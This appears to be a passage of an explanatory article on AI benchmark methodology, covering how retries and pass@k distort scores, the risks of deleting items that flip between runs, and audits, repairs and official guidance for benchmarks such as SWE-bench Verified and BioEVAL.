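Retries can exaggerate differences as well as hide them. Allowing three attempts raises an item's pass probability from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which changes faster than *p* when *p* is below about 0.42. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the pass probability with three attempts rises from 0.27 to 0.66. Retrying therefore exaggerates progress on hard items. It also conceals decline on easy items, which make up most of a regression suite.

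It also rewards luck. A model that guesses among four options passes 58% of the time if it gets three tries. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of someone who needs one particular number on a twenty-sided die and succeeds 99.4% of the time with 100 rolls. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts such a score where tasks are simple, a reliable checker can pick out the successful attempt, and no person has to deal with the failures. Otherwise, a user who sees one success in ten attempts will conclude that the product is bad.

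### Whose randomness is it?

t0yv0 has a broader objection to treating evaluations like flaky tests. Retrying is often reasonable in ordinary software, where engineers know that their own program is deterministic and the test fails because some outside service was briefly down. With a language model, the randomness is part of the system under test. A failed attempt is then a genuine observation of how often the system fails, and discarding it biases the measurement. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* makes a similar complaint about evaluation pipelines that treat models as deterministic functions.

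The usual software standard, in which every test must pass, also becomes unworkable. If a team has 1,024 independent tests and wants a 90% chance of a run with no random failures, each test can fail at most about once in 10,000 runs. t0yv0 estimates that confirming such a low rate takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The alternative is to count passes over many attempts and accept some uncertainty.

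The objection is right about borderline items, but some of the randomness in a benchmark comes from erratic graders and from resource limits like those that Anthropic tested, rather than from the model. An evaluator can fairly repeat an attempt if the logs show that the server crashed before the model received the question. The crash has to be the reason for the repeat. If evaluators repeat attempts because they failed, they will replace unlucky failures but keep lucky passes on a faulty setup.

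Some faulty items never flip, and these need to be found too. Anthropic considers a task most often broken if a leading model has a 0% pass rate over many attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. A researcher then found vague instructions, tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, the faults may not explain the whole gap. But averaging more attempts under the original conditions would only have made the 42% estimate more precise, without correcting the faults.

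### Deleting the items that flip

Suppose a benchmark has 100 sound items. Two successive versions of a model always solve 40 of them and never solve another 40. On the remaining 20, the pass probability rises from 0.5 for the first version to 0.8 for the second. Only those 20 can flip, so an evaluator who deletes the items with the highest flip rates deletes the only items on which the model improved.

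| Items scored | Older version | Newer version | Gain | Typical error of the gain, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50% | 56% | 6 points | 2.9 points |
| The 80 that never flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The shortened benchmark gives the same wrong result on every run. Anyone who judged a benchmark by how little its scores vary would think that removing the flagged items had improved it.

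Deleting the 20 items would be right if each had two equally defensible answers and both versions picked between them at random. The items would then add no information and about 3 points of noise to any comparison. Their flip rate would be about 0.5 in this case too, so someone has to read the items to know which case applies.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Deleting all 138 would also have removed about 56 tasks with no material fault and left only tasks that o3 already solved consistently, which are of little use for comparing stronger models.

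This is close to a test of flagging items by rerunning them, but it doesn't test the flip rate. The 138 tasks can include some that o3 failed on all 64 attempts, and those tasks never flip. The engineers also didn't review the other 362 tasks for comparison.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. A flip from fail to pass on a faulty item can therefore indicate memorisation.

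Reviewers don't always agree on what to delete either. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The audit's automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. At least 49 tasks would be kept or deleted depending on which review the maintainer followed.

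*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, used a form of quarantine with human review. After testing 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. They shuffled the two sets together so that reviewers couldn't tell which set a question came from. After the review, they removed two questions and withheld 19 from scoring until experts had revised them. A flip count would have ranked these 40 questions low because the models mostly agreed on them, yet about half needed attention.

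### Averaging, repairing and reporting both scores

Averaging more attempts reduces the noise while keeping every item. In the 100-item example, ten attempts per version cut the typical error in the measured gain from 2.9 points to 0.9, and only the 20 varying items need the extra runs. This is the best response when the items are sound, but it doesn't fix a wrong answer key.

Repairing a faulty item, unlike deleting it, keeps its subject in the benchmark. It also allows a cleaner experiment because the evaluator can compare results on the old and new versions of the same question. *HLE-Verified* (2026) did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. When the researchers corrected errors in a question's wording, models tended to become more confident in their answers.

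Repairs can also introduce new faults. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. These were question-writing flaws, which don't always make a score wrong. Even so, a person should check a model's repairs before they go into a benchmark.

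Repairing an item also makes its earlier results incomparable with later ones. If only the answer key or grader changed, the evaluator can rescore saved responses from every model. If the wording changed, the evaluator has to rerun every model on the item, and older models may no longer be available.

The third option is to publish the score with and without the flagged items. In the 100-item example, readers would see from the two rows of the table that the entire gain comes from 20 items, and would know to inspect those items before believing the gain.

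Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on real benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their AI auditor checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them. Removing the tasks with reported problems raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some model rankings. Human reviewers fully confirmed 92% of 25 major faults sampled from SWE-bench Verified, but 73% of 56 sampled across 12 benchmarks.

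The higher averages don't prove that the faults had lowered the models' scores, because removing any group of hard tasks raises an average. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* raises this problem with an experiment in which removing badly written questions changed model rankings more than removing questions at random, since the badly written questions might also have differed in content or difficulty. A fairer comparison would be to remove sound items that are equally hard, or to repair the faulty ones and retest every model.

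Official guidance supports repeated attempts and careful records. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The Network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

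The Network advises evaluators to run several trials per item and to state how they combine the results, because passing at least once in *k* attempts, passing most attempts and the average pass rate measure different things. When evaluators find a problem, it advises them to document it, decide whether to rerun the affected part and record what they changed. It also recommends keeping full logs and giving each revision of an evaluation its own version number. The guidance doesn't set a flip rate or any other threshold for deleting an item.
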